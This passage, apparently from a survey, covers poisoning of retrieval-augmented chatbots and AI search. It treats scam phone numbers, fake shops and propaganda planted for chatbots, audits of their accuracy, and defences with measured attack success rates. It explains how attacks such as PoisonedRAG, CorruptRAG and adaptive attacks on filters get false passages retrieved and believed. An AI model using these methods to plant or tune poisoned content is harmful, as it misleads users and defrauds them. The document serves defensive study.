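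Zhang and colleagues estimated the possible effect by giving Co-STORM 460 questions adapted from Reddit posts about supplements and similar substances, and adding a recommendation for a compound that doesn't exist. The agent received this recommendation for 21.5% of the questions and named the compound in its report for 10%. These rates were well below those for restaurants, partly because the questions were more varied and no single page came up for most of them.

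Scammers also plant false telephone numbers for chatbots to repeat. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) describes research published in September by Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, who found active campaigns against 374 brands, including Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase. The scammers publish thousands of posts a day containing false customer-service numbers on social media and on government and university websites. Emojis and unusual characters in the numbers help them get past filters, and archived copies remain available after a website deletes the original. Someone who asks a chatbot how to cancel a flight may then be given one of these numbers and reach a call centre that offers real help at inflated prices.

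The count of 374 brands measures attempts, and the article doesn't give the share of answers that contained a false number. The security firm Aurascape studied a similar campaign. Its press release, reposted by AM 920 The Answer as *Aurascape Researchers Expose New AI Attack*, describes tests in which AI systems retrieved pages full of scam numbers but still gave an airline's correct number. In other cases the planted pages did change the answer. Gizmodo reports that scam numbers appeared in answers from Perplexity and in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results.

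Lasker and colleagues reported their findings to Google and OpenAI. Google replied that its programme for rewarding reports of security flaws does not cover misleading AI answers. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible" because answers vary from one query to the next. Answers do vary, but a system that gives the scammer's number one time in twenty would still harm many people. The variation is a reason to ask the same question many times and report how often the scammer's number appears.

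Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, describes a test in which the company Podqi asked chatbots shopping questions about some 151 brands, such as where to buy them and whether they ship abroad. The test produced 6,795 answers, according to Antipov (2026) in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*. It counted a site as risky if the site impersonated a real retailer, posed as one that had closed, or sold knockoffs. Risky sites appeared in 4% of Gemini's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 15% of Perplexity's.

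Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and only 9% warned against it. ChatGPT warned most often, in 24% of these cases. Smaller brands fared worse than large ones, and questions about a brand's regional websites seemed to bring up more risky sites than others, so the overall rates depend a good deal on which questions Podqi chose. TechSpot describes cloned shops that appeared in ChatGPT's results in 2026. They posed as the British retailers Russell & Bromley and Dunelm, took orders and card details, and delivered nothing.

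Political influence campaigns are harder to assess. Johnson (2026), in *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot*, reports on a network of fake local news sites covering 14 US states. Researchers believe it is meant to make chatbots favour certain candidates, but its existence doesn't show that it changed any chatbot's answers or anyone's vote.

### How chatbots handle state propaganda

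NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published in August 2026, is the best evidence against the more alarming claims. NPR, the US public broadcaster, worked with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods and rates news sites. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and for each wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine, so one question asked why Ukraine had bombed it.

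In mid-July, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR collected ordinary search results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex, and AI summaries from all but Yandex. An answer counted as a debunking only if it corrected the claim at the start, accurately analysed the claim or its sources, and reached the right conclusion. NPR labelled an answer "muddled" if it met only some of these conditions.

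The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time, and all six rejected the false premise about the monastery. When asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts.

NPR compared chatbots with search engines by counting only complete failures, in which nothing challenged the falsehood. A search page failed if every relevant link repeated the story uncritically. The chatbots failed less often, even though this standard favors search engines. A single better link was enough for a page to pass, even if hardly anyone would click on it.

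The AI summaries debunked the stories more often than not, but they failed more often than the search results did. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the stories, Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on at most 14 summaries.

Google objected that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that the questions were rare and unlike normal use. DuckDuckGo made similar points. Microsoft said that its answers were based on search results and that it encourages users to check the sources. Google's first objection is partly valid for the debunking rate, which gives no credit for partly useful answers, but less so for the comparison with search engines, which counted only complete failures. Its second objection is fair if someone reads the result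 as an error rate for everyday questions. But people do ask about propaganda when it is in the news, and those are the questions where this kind of error matters.

Meta AI gave a muddled answer when asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in French hospitals had stayed in France illegally. It attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which never published it; a pro-Russian network had spread a video imitating the magazine. Meta AI didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation, so a reader who stopped after the first paragraph would have believed the story.

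The test based its 30 questions on only 15 stories, so differences between individual products may be due to chance. NewsGuard had also already investigated every story, and a chatbot with web access can find published fact-checks. The test doesn't measure how chatbots treat falsehoods that nobody has investigated yet.

### Why the audits disagree

In a 2025 audit, NewsGuard found that leading chatbots repeated false claims in the news 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. But over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, probably because more of them had gained web search.

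If every answer either repeated the false claim, debunked it or declined, the chatbots debunked 51% of the claims in the first year and 65% in the second. They also repeated more of them in the second year, 35% compared with 18%. In the first year they answered 69% of the time, and 26% of those answers repeated the falsehood. If they had answered every question at that error rate, they would have repeated 26% of the claims. The other nine points may mean that their answers got worse, or that the questions they used to decline were the hard ones.

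Two earlier NewsGuard audits produced figures similar to those from its later audit in 2025. In July 2024, ten models repeated stories from one Russian operation 31.75% of the time. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the models treated the operation's fake newspapers, such as the "Boston Times", as real local ones. In March 2025, chatbots repeated claims from the Pravda network in about a third of their responses, according to Sadeghi, who led that audit. The network's 182 web domains publish about 3.6 million articles a year.

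Chatbots may have improved a lot since then, as the products NPR tested are newer. But the tests used different claims, prompts and scoring, so the difference between their results doesn't measure the improvement. NPR's remaining quarter of answers also includes muddled ones, so fewer than a quarter were complete failures.

Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) tested six chatbots on true news reports. Each day for two weeks in February, researchers wrote 150 multiple-choice questions from that day's coverage by six regional BBC News services, for a total of 2,100 questions and 12,600 answers. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, Grok 4 95.0% and Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%.

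Free-text answers to a parallel set of questions scored 16 to 17 points lower. Drawing the questions from BBC articles also affected the ranking, because the BBC restricts AI companies' access to its site. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its responses and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. A company that respects the restrictions will do worse on these questions, however good its search is.

The four leading models scored 88 to 96% on ordinary questions, but scores fell sharply when the researchers added one false detail to questions about the US and Canada, such as a statement attributed to the wrong person. Grok 4 then scored 70% and GPT-5 only 19%. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but gave the right final answer only 55% of the time. Grok 4 flagged just 59% but scored highest because its search often found the correct facts anyway.

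NPR's leading questions also contained false premises, yet the chatbots rejected most of them. One likely reason is that state propaganda is widely publicised and attracts rebuttals. When a researcher has just invented a detail about that morning's news, there is no published rebuttal to find, so the model has to find the original report and detect the mismatch.

### Questions with few reliable pages

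Chatbots sometimes cite Kremlin-linked sites. *LLMs grooming or data voids* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) compared two explanations. One is that Russia has flooded the web with articles to influence language models, which some people call grooming. The other is that good sources barely cover some topics, so a search finds little besides these sites. Researchers call such topics data voids. The small study found little evidence of grooming and attributed the citations mostly to data voids.

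The two explanations are easier to reconcile than the paper's title suggests, because attempts to influence chatbots work best where reliable information is scarce. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) mentions earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target data voids for this reason. Riddle, an online journal about Russia, argues that the study doesn't contradict NewsGuard's findings, since false stories spread on obscure topics until someone refutes them.

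Planted pages have more influence when few genuine pages cover a topic. Suppose a chatbot reads ten pages, and an attacker has published five that rank as well as the genuine ones. If there are 95 genuine pages, the ten will include half a planted page on average, and often none. If there are only five genuine pages, the chatbot will read all five planted ones, which will make up half of its evidence. The laboratory attacks also became much weaker when researchers added more passages with the right answer.

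The model's memory is also less help on obscure topics, and other pages may not contradict a false claim about one. Landymore recalls a BBC journalist who invented a career for himself as a champion hot-dog eater and got ChatGPT to repeat it to other users. Presumably no other website contradicted his claim.

Marketing firms have tested models on invented companies, with mixed results. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that the agency Fractl placed a fictitious company beside five real competitors in simulated search results. Six of the nine models recommended it in at least 94% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the newest model in the test, was the only one that consistently left the company out and explained that it couldn't verify it. This suggests that better models can treat missing evidence as a warning, though it is one test by an agency that works in this business. Ahrefs' *I Ran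 an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* describes a live test with questions about an invented brand called Xarumei. Two versions of ChatGPT answered 53 or 54 of the 56 questions well, and Gemini often declined to treat the brand as real because it found no trace of it.

Gaps in coverage can also affect a whole language. In the Stanford audit, the chatbots averaged 79.3% on questions from the BBC's Hindi service and 88.9 to 91.3% on those from the other five services. The models read Hindi well, but their searches often missed the Hindi article and returned an English page on a similar subject. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. All the queries came from servers in the United States, which may have made this worse. Where a government controls the press, a language may have plenty of pages but few independent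 ones. NPR mentions a study in *Nature* that found models more positive about China's leaders when researchers asked in Chinese rather than English.

How easily a scammer can plant a false telephone number depends on how many pages answer the particular question, even for companies as well known as Lufthansa and Chase. Thousands of pages discuss Lufthansa, but perhaps only a few official ones give the right number for changing a booking, and a scammer can easily publish more pages than that.

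NPR also found that Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in the answers where it failed to debunk a story. The sites may have misled it, or these stories may have attracted little independent coverage, which would explain both the citations and the failures. NPR describes a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich that supports the importance of coverage more directly. In that study, AI tools gave false information more often when dubious sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

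### Errors that the model adds

AI search products can give wrong answers even when no false page is involved. Perplexity told Ahrefs that Xarumei, an invented brand, made smartphones because it had confused the name with Xiaomi, a real company. A reader can open the cited page to tell such mistakes from errors in the sources. If the page contains the false statement, the model has repeated it; otherwise, the model may have invented it or taken it from an uncited page.

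According to NPR, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the sources cited in Google's AI Overviews did not support about one in nine factual claims. A small fraction of the unsupported claims were fabricated, and the rest lacked citations but were not necessarily false. Google replied that an overview may draw on several pages and on additional searches.

An answer can also be wrong when the page is accurate and the model has copied it correctly. The Stanford researchers cite a question about India's share of the world's merchant sailors. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but one chatbot found an English industry site that gave 10 to 12%, and answered 10%. Such substitutions made up 32.7% of the 1,497 wrong answers in the audit. In another 38.8%, the model found nothing relevant enough. Once a model had the right article, it nearly always gave the right answer. So most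 of these errors arose in the search, even though nobody had tampered with a page.

An older test gave the chatbots a task that left more room for invention. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from real news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. More than 60% of the answers were wrong, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3, and the tools rarely declined to answer when they couldn't find the article. The low score is compatible with the Stanford results because a chatbot can learn the main facts of an event from any of many reports, whereas this test required the one correct web address.

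Help Net Security's *You can’t trust AI chatbots not to serve you phishing pages* describes a test in which the security firm Netcraft asked chatbots running on GPT-4.1 for the login pages of 50 brands. About a third of the suggested domains did not belong to the brand. A few belonged to unrelated businesses, but 29% of all the suggested domains were unregistered, parked or inactive, and an attacker could have claimed many of them for phishing.

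Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that models consistently invent the same kinds of domain for real brands, and that criminals now register these domains to catch visitors sent by AI systems. Unit 42 monitored invented domains and identified some of them 18 to 51 days before an attacker registered them. A user who follows a link to an invented domain gets an error message until an attacker registers the domain and puts a page there.

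## Detecting and removing bad passages

Operators of a retrieval system can try to catch a bad passage before it enters the corpus, during ranking, after retrieval, while the language model processes it, or after someone reports a wrong answer. Most methods rely on traces of the attacker's work, such as a passage that matches the question very closely or several passages that agree. These features also occur in honest passages, but less often.

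### Controlling who can write to the corpus

The earliest control is to limit who can add or edit documents. It relies on a document's origin, so it works however well the attacker writes. A company can restrict who saves files to its document store, record every change and have someone review new material. One of the research systems that Xu and colleagues describe attaches a cryptographic record of origin to the evidence behind each answer.

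Such a record shows where a text came from, but not whether it is true, and an insider with write access can still plant a falsehood. The operator of a web search product can choose which sites to include, but can't control who publishes. With a stored copy of Wikipedia, the operator could leave out the latest edits until volunteers have had time to check them, though the copy would then be slightly out of date.

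Researchers have paid little attention to defending the corpus itself. Xu and colleagues found that the attacks in 42 of 64 papers start by planting material in the corpus, but the defences in only 4 of 56 papers work mainly at that stage. Two of those four papers are about tracing planted texts after an attack.

### Why most filters wait until after retrieval

An operator could also run an automatic filter over the whole corpus, but planted passages are so rare that most of the passages it removed would be legitimate. Suppose a corpus of 10 million passages contains 1,000 planted ones, and a filter catches 95% of the planted passages and wrongly removes 1% of the legitimate ones. It would remove 950 planted passages and 99,990 legitimate ones, so about 99% of the passages it removed would be legitimate.

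In general, the share of removed passages that are planted is

πt / [πt + (1 − π)f]

where π is the share of all passages that are planted, t is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

Planted passages make up more of what the filter removes when it processes only the top-k passages for a question that an attacker has targeted, because planted passages are common there. If one of five passages is planted, π is 0.2, and about 96% of the removed passages are planted.

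However, the operator doesn't know which questions attackers have targeted, so the filter has to run on all of them. Suppose attackers target one question in 1,000 and plant four of the five passages retrieved for it. Out of the 5,000 passages retrieved for all 1,000 questions, the filter would remove about 4 planted ones and 50 legitimate ones, so 93% of its removals would still be mistakes. These mistakes do less damage than deleting legitimate passages from the corpus, because each passage remains available for other questions and the reader usually has four more.

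### Rerankers

A reranker can block an attack even if its training data contained no planted texts, as the CorruptRAG results showed. Yang and colleagues tested two such rerankers, MiniLM and ELECTRA, with Llama 3 8B as the reader. The table shows the percentage of questions from Natural Questions for which each attack succeeded.

| Planted text | No reranker | MiniLM | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
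| Instructions to the model | 67.2 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| PoisonedRAG | 72.6 | 34.8 | 31.6 |
| CorruptRAG, first version | 85.8 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| CorruptRAG, second version | 85.0 | 27.2 | 27.4 |
| Plain false text | 37.0 | 27.6 | 30.2 |

Yang and colleagues added the question to every candidate passage before reranking, so planted texts no longer gained an advantage from containing a copy of it. They also argue that because a reranker processes the question and the passage together, it can give a low score to a passage in which the inserted question doesn't fit the surrounding text.

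Reranking makes plain false text only slightly less effective, because that text has no inserted question. After reranking, PoisonedRAG and the second version of CorruptRAG succeeded about as often as plain false text did. This suggests that rerankers remove most of the advantage of the attacker's tricks, but that a relevant false statement still works. A reranker is still worth having, since it also raised accuracy without an attack from 33.4% to 37.4% with MiniLM and to 41.4% with ELECTRA.

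### Fluency, rewording and duplicates

Some early attacks planted strings of meaningless characters, which have high perplexity because a language model predicts them poorly. A filter can remove passages whose perplexity exceeds a set limit. But PoisonedRAG's texts consist of an ordinary question followed by prose from a language model. In *TrustRAG*, Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the perplexity of planted and clean texts overlapped considerably, so a limit strict enough to catch most planted texts would also remove many clean ones.

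Zou and colleagues had also found perplexity insufficient, and two other simple defenses did little better. When they reworded the questions before the search, the attack still succeeded at least 79% of the time on all three datasets. Removing exact duplicates made no difference because the language model had worded each planted text differently.

### Planted texts that resemble one another

Several texts written to support the same false answer to the same question usually have similar vectors. The first stage of TrustRAG therefore divides the retrieved passages into two groups by vector and removes a group whose members are unusually similar. It also compares the wording within each group to avoid discarding genuine passages grouped with a single planted one.

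In a second stage, the language model writes out information from its training that is relevant to the question, compares it with the remaining passages, and answers from the source it rates as more reliable. The table shows the percentage of PoisonedRAG attacks that succeeded on Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B.

| Planted passages out of five | No defence | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
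| 5 | 98 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 98 | 19 | 1 |
| 3 | 97 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 93 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 73 | 50 | 9 |

The first stage does little against a single planted text, because there is no other planted text for it to resemble. The second stage handles that case much better, but it depends on the model's memory. Llama could answer 70% of these questions without any passages, so the defence would probably be weaker on obscure subjects.

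The full method took about 2.2 times as long as an undefended system on these questions, and the first stage alone took 1.4 times as long. Without an attack, the first stage lowered accuracy from 71% to 65%, but the full method raised it to 82%.

*SeCon-RAG* (2025) applies a similar test before the system chooses its top-k passages. It groups the corpus by subject and drops documents whose vectors lie too close to the centre of their group.

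Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, improve on the grouping step. They retrieve ten passages instead of five, remove near-identical copies and measure the distance from each remaining passage to its nearest neighbour. They sort these distances and set the grouping limit at the middle of the largest gap between neighbouring values. This adapts the limit to each question, since passages on some subjects are more alike than passages on others.

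One question was what a football statistics organisation had voted Kasper Schmeichel's father in 1992. The right answer is the world's best goalkeeper, but five planted texts gave "World's Best Defender". The planted texts had nearest-neighbour distances of at most 0.36, while the other five passages had distances of at least 0.61. The limit was therefore 0.49, so only the planted texts formed a group.

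GuardRAG gives each group a suspicion score:

score = cos(q, μ) × log(n + 1) / σ

Here q is the question's vector, μ is the average of the group's vectors, n is the number of passages in the group and σ is their average distance from μ. The cosine, cos(q, μ), measures how closely the group matches the question. Large, compact groups that match the question well therefore score highest. GuardRAG removes the highest-scoring group that has at least three passages.

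Jiao and colleagues tested GuardRAG on 100 questions from each of three datasets, with five planted passages per question. Against the standard version of the PoisonedRAG attack, GuardRAG removed 95 to 100% of the planted passages and 3 to 10% of the genuine ones. The attack's success rate against GPT-4o fell from between 23 and 40% to between 0 and 8%, depending on the dataset. GuardRAG took 7.7 seconds per question, compared with 1.6 to 12 seconds for three other defences. It used the fewest tokens of the four because the grouping needs no extra calls to a language model and the model that answers the question receives fewer passages.

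GuardRAG's main weakness is that it can remove genuine passages, because they can also resemble one another. For a question about which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in, five planted passages gave Montgomery County and four genuine ones gave Lehigh County. All nine were so similar that GuardRAG put them in one group and removed them, leaving only an advertisement for apartments. The model still answered correctly, probably from its training.

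In a test without planted texts, Jiao and colleagues added correct passages that made the same point in different words. GuardRAG then removed 35.6% of the legitimate passages, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. Agreement between independent passages is normally good evidence, so a filter like this can remove the passages that best support an answer.

An attacker who knows how a filter works can usually weaken it. When Jiao and colleagues simulated such an attack, it succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 3 to 8% for three standard attacks in the same setting. Xu and colleagues report that few defence papers include a test of this kind. They also warn that ranking defences by their published results is unreliable because each paper sets its own conditions.

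### Words from the question and the answer

Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, filter each passage by its wording, so their method doesn't need several planted texts. A planted text has to match the question and supply an answer, and it often contains little else. A small language model first answers the question from the passage alone. The filter, called FilterRAG, then calculates

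density = occurrences of words related to the question or that answer / number of different words in the passage

and removes passages with a density of 0.2 or more. For example, a passage of 40 different words in which related words occur 12 times has a density of 0.3, so the filter removes it. A broader passage of 80 different words with 8 such occurrences has a density of 0.1 and stays.

With GPT-4 on Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG cut accuracy from 83.3% to 11.9%. The filter restored it to 81.8% and reduced the attack's success rate from 87% to 3%. The limit needs careful tuning. On MS-MARCO, a limit of 0.1 removed nearly all the planted texts, but also so many legitimate ones that accuracy was only 62.4%. At 0.2, planted texts made up 6.5% of the passages that reached the reader, and accuracy was 84.0%. At 0.5, they made up 76.5%, and accuracy fell to 28.0%. A second version, which combines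 the density with several other measures in a trained classifier, was usually somewhat more accurate.

The test favoured the filter in some ways. For each question, the filter received four passages, exactly two of which were planted, and the reader needed only two. Edemacu and colleagues also tested it only against PoisonedRAG. In practice, a help page that repeats a customer's question and answers it in one sentence would also have a high density, so the filter might remove the most useful legitimate passage.

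### The reader's activations

A detector can also use the reader's activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it processes a prompt. In *RevPRAG*, Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024) recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, both when the reader answered correctly from accurate passages and when a planted text produced the attacker's answer. They trained a small network to separate the two sets of recordings, then classified each new answer by the most similar of 100 labelled examples.

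In tests on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO with five models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, the detector caught 97.0 to 99.9% of the answers that planted texts had caused and wrongly flagged 0.1 to 7.0% of the correct ones. It worked about as well when only one of the five passages was planted, and took about two milliseconds per answer.

Half of the examples in the speed test came from attacks, but the base rate in a real system would presumably be far lower. If attacks caused one answer in 1,000, a detector with a 98% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about ten correct answers for every one caused by an attack.

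Tan and colleagues argue that a model's activations differ when it produces a poisoned answer, but it isn't clear what the detector responds to. The detector might respond to a conflict between the passage and the model's memory. But detection was also above 97% for GPT-2 XL, an old model with 1.5 billion parameters that probably didn't know many of the answers, so the detector may also depend on how planted texts are written. The two sets of recordings had no separate category for true passages that correct an outdated memory, so the results don't show whether such passages would cause false alarms.

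The method requires access to the model's internals, which the provider of a commercial model has but its customers usually don't. It also flags only the answer, so someone still has to find the passage responsible and produce a better answer.

### Honest mistakes and tracing

A page that is wrong by mistake would pass most of these filters. If a museum forgets to update the opening hours on its website, the page still comes from the proper source, is written in normal prose, contains no copied question and has no planted pages supporting it. The error can be found only by comparing the page with another passage, the model's memory or the museum's actual hours.

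*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, which traces bad passages using a question and the wrong answer that a user has reported. It retrieves the top-k passages for the question and has a language model judge whether each one leads to the reported answer. It removes those that do and retrieves again, until it has found k passages that the model judges harmless.

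The reported answer is a much more specific signal than fluency or similarity because it identifies the claim to look for. The prompt tells the model to ignore its background knowledge and judge whether the passage contributes to that answer. The method could therefore presumably catch the museum's outdated page too, although Zhang and colleagues tested it on three poisoning attacks. They also report that it can detect when a wrong answer did not come from planted text, which matters because the model itself may have made the mistake.

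Tracing can't protect the first person who receives the wrong answer, and it works only if somebody notices the error. Someone who calls a scammer's number and gets a flight changed at an inflated price may never report it. A company's rival could also report a correct answer as wrong, and the same procedure could then remove the passages that support it, so the operator should check a report before deleting anything.

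*Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) scores how responsible each text is for a wrong answer, using signals from both the retrieval and the response. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) looks for the planted characters inside a passage, so an operator could delete one false comment from a useful Reddit thread and keep the rest.

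## Limiting how far one passage can move the answer

A filter may miss the one planted passage that would change the answer, so some defences are designed to limit the effect of bad text that reaches the model. The strictest offer certified robustness, a proof that the answer stays correct if at most a stated number of the retrieved passages are bad.

### Answering from each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, the first defence of this kind for free-text answers. The reader model normally gets all the passages in one prompt, so one passage can change how the model treats the others, for instance if it contains a claim that they are outdated. RobustRAG instead gives the model one passage at a time and then combines the answers, so a bad passage can spoil only the answer that came from it.

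For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a majority vote. Suppose seven of ten passages lead the reader to answer A, one leads it to answer B, and two produce "I don't know". If an attacker replaces two of the A passages with texts that support B, A still wins 5 to 3, but replacing three makes it a 4–4 tie. The certificate therefore covers two bad passages, whatever text they contain.

Each replacement can take one vote from the leader and give it to the runner-up, so b replaced passages can't change the result as long as

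lead > 2b

The lead here is 6, which is enough for b = 2 but not for b = 3. An attacker who can only add pages is weaker, because new pages push out only the lowest-ranked passages. If the two passages without an answer rank last and the next one up supports A, A still leads 6 to 4 after the attacker adds three pages, so the certificate covers three added pages.

The proof protects whichever answer leads, even if that answer is a mistake repeated in seven passages. Xiang and colleagues count a question toward certified accuracy only if the protected answer is also right.

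Free-text answers are harder to count, since "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG has two methods for them. The first extracts keywords from each separate answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and has the reader write a final answer from these keywords alone. A keyword counts only once per answer, so repeating it doesn't help an attacker. With ten usable answers, the threshold in the short-answer tests was two, so a single bad passage could get a keyword through only if another answer also contained it.

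To certify a question, the researchers start from clean passages and find the borderline words that an attacker could push over the threshold. They run the reader on every combination of these words and record the worst answer. With more than about 15 borderline words, there are too many combinations to check, and the question counts as uncertified.

The second method combines the answers one token at a time. The reader predicts the next token from each passage separately, and RobustRAG adds up the probabilities. No probability can exceed 1, so one bad passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. For long answers, if the leading token's margin over the second is too small, RobustRAG uses the token the reader would write without any passages.

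The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, given ten passages from Google Search per question. RealtimeQA is a set of questions about current events. "Certified" is the percentage of questions that the model is guaranteed to answer correctly whatever an attacker writes in one added passage.

| Test and method | No defence, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
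| RealtimeQA, multiple choice, vote | 79 | 78 | 69 |
| RealtimeQA, short answers, keywords | 61 | 64 | 34 |
| RealtimeQA, short answers, token by token | 61 | 61 | 31 |
| Natural Questions, keywords | 57 | 56 | 31 |
| Natural Questions, token by token | 57 | 53 | 36 |

Each test had only 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. The best-known result is for another model, Mistral 7B, which scored 71% on short-answer RealtimeQA with the keyword method and had a certified accuracy of 38%. If the attacker can replace any one passage instead of adding one, certified accuracy falls to 28%.

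Certified accuracy is a lower limit, and the attacks in the study reduced accuracy much less than that limit allows. One planted false passage cut Mistral's accuracy on RealtimeQA to 16% without a defence, but Mistral still scored 72% with the keyword method. The defence uses ten prompts, but answering took only 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as without it because each prompt is short.

### What isolation gives up

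Some questions, such as the earlier one about the title that Kasper Schmeichel's father won in 1992, need facts from more than one passage. One passage might name Peter Schmeichel as the father, and another might report Peter's title without mentioning Kasper. A model that reads the passages separately may answer "I don't know" each time, unless it already knows who Kasper's father is.

Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage can answer. For questions that need several passages, they suggest splitting the question into simpler ones. RobustRAG can also put neighbouring passages into groups, but ten passages in groups of three give only four votes, so one bad passage affects a quarter of the votes instead of a tenth. However, isolating passages should also block an attack like InceptionRAG, which splits a false claim across two harmless-looking texts.

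The certificate also depends on how many passages contain the answer, and often few do. *Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) collected ten Google results for each of about 1,000 questions and found that roughly 70% of the passages did not directly contain the right answer. If three passages support A and seven support no answer, the lead is 3, and the certificate covers one replaced passage. The shortage of passages containing the answer probably explains much of the gap between clean and certified accuracy.

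No method that relies only on the passages can work when most of the relevant ones are bad. RobustRAG's certified accuracy was zero when five of the ten passages were bad. A later comparison with other methods shows that a vote among mostly false passages can be worse than no defence.

### Using search rank to break ties

RobustRAG treats the first search result and the tenth alike. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) argue in *ReliabilityRAG* that this wastes the information in the ranking, because search companies have spent more than two decades making it hard to push bad pages to the top.

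Their system, ReliabilityRAG, also has the reader answer from each passage separately and drops passages that produce "I don't know". A small language model trained to compare statements then checks every pair of answers for a contradiction. ReliabilityRAG finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict one another and gives those passages to the reader in full. If two sets are equally large, it takes the one with the higher-ranked passages, so it would choose passages 1, 2 and 3 over passages 1, 2 and 5.

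Because the reader gets whole passages at the end, it can write a longer answer than it could from a list of keywords. The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini with ten passages, one of which contained a planted instruction. The biography column gives scores out of 100, assigned by a language model judge.

| Defence | Natural Questions: no attack | First passage bad | Tenth passage bad | Biographies: no attack | First passage bad | Tenth passage bad |
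|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

Checking every possible set is practical for up to about 20 passages, which have roughly a million subsets. For more passages, ReliabilityRAG draws small random samples that favour high ranks, has the reader answer from each sample, and compares those answers instead. In the tests with 50 passages, it drew 20 samples of two, and each passage was 10% less likely to be drawn than the one ranked just above it. The first passage was therefore about 175 times as likely to be drawn as the last, which had about a 2% chance of appearing in any of the 20 samples. A passage at rank 50 could therefore have little effect on the answer, whether it was planted or honest.

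ReliabilityRAG's guarantee is weaker than RobustRAG's in an important way. It concerns the chance that the chosen set contains no bad passage, and it depends on how well the small model detects contradictions. If detection were perfect, the system would select exactly the honest passages whenever they were in the majority. With imperfect detection, the proof allows at most a fifth of the passages to be bad. It also requires the rate of false alarms between two honest answers to stay below

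μ / m

where m is the number of honest passages and μ is a constant smaller than one half. With eight honest passages the rate must be below about 6%, and with 40 it must be below 1.25%.

So the proof requires many passages, but it allows fewer errors as the number of passages grows. The model that Shen and colleagues used to detect contradictions is right about 91% of the time on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately hard one. Those tests also count other errors, so the rate of false alarms may be lower than the scores suggest, but it isn't clear that a real system would meet the proof's condition. The good results in the table are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

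The two papers disagree about whether to rely on rank, although they share several authors. Xiang and colleagues chose not to because attackers can manipulate it. Each position is reasonable for a different kind of attacker. Someone with a new website will find it hard to reach the top of a search page, but someone who comments on a popular Reddit thread, as in the simulated attack on research agents, benefits from the rank the thread already has.

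### Reducing attention to less credible passages

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CrAM*, intervene inside the reader. Their method starts with a credibility score for each passage and rescales the scores so that the highest becomes 1 and the lowest becomes 0:

rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

It then multiplies the reader's attention to each passage's tokens by that passage's rescaled score. A passage with a middling score still has some influence, whereas a filter would have to keep or discard it.

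CrAM does this only in some of the attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention. To choose them, the researchers took 100 questions, each with one false passage, and muted that passage in one head at a time. They kept the heads where muting it most reduced the probability of the wrong answer. Llama 3 8B scored 36.9% on Natural Questions with the change applied to only the chosen heads, but 22.4% with it applied to every head.

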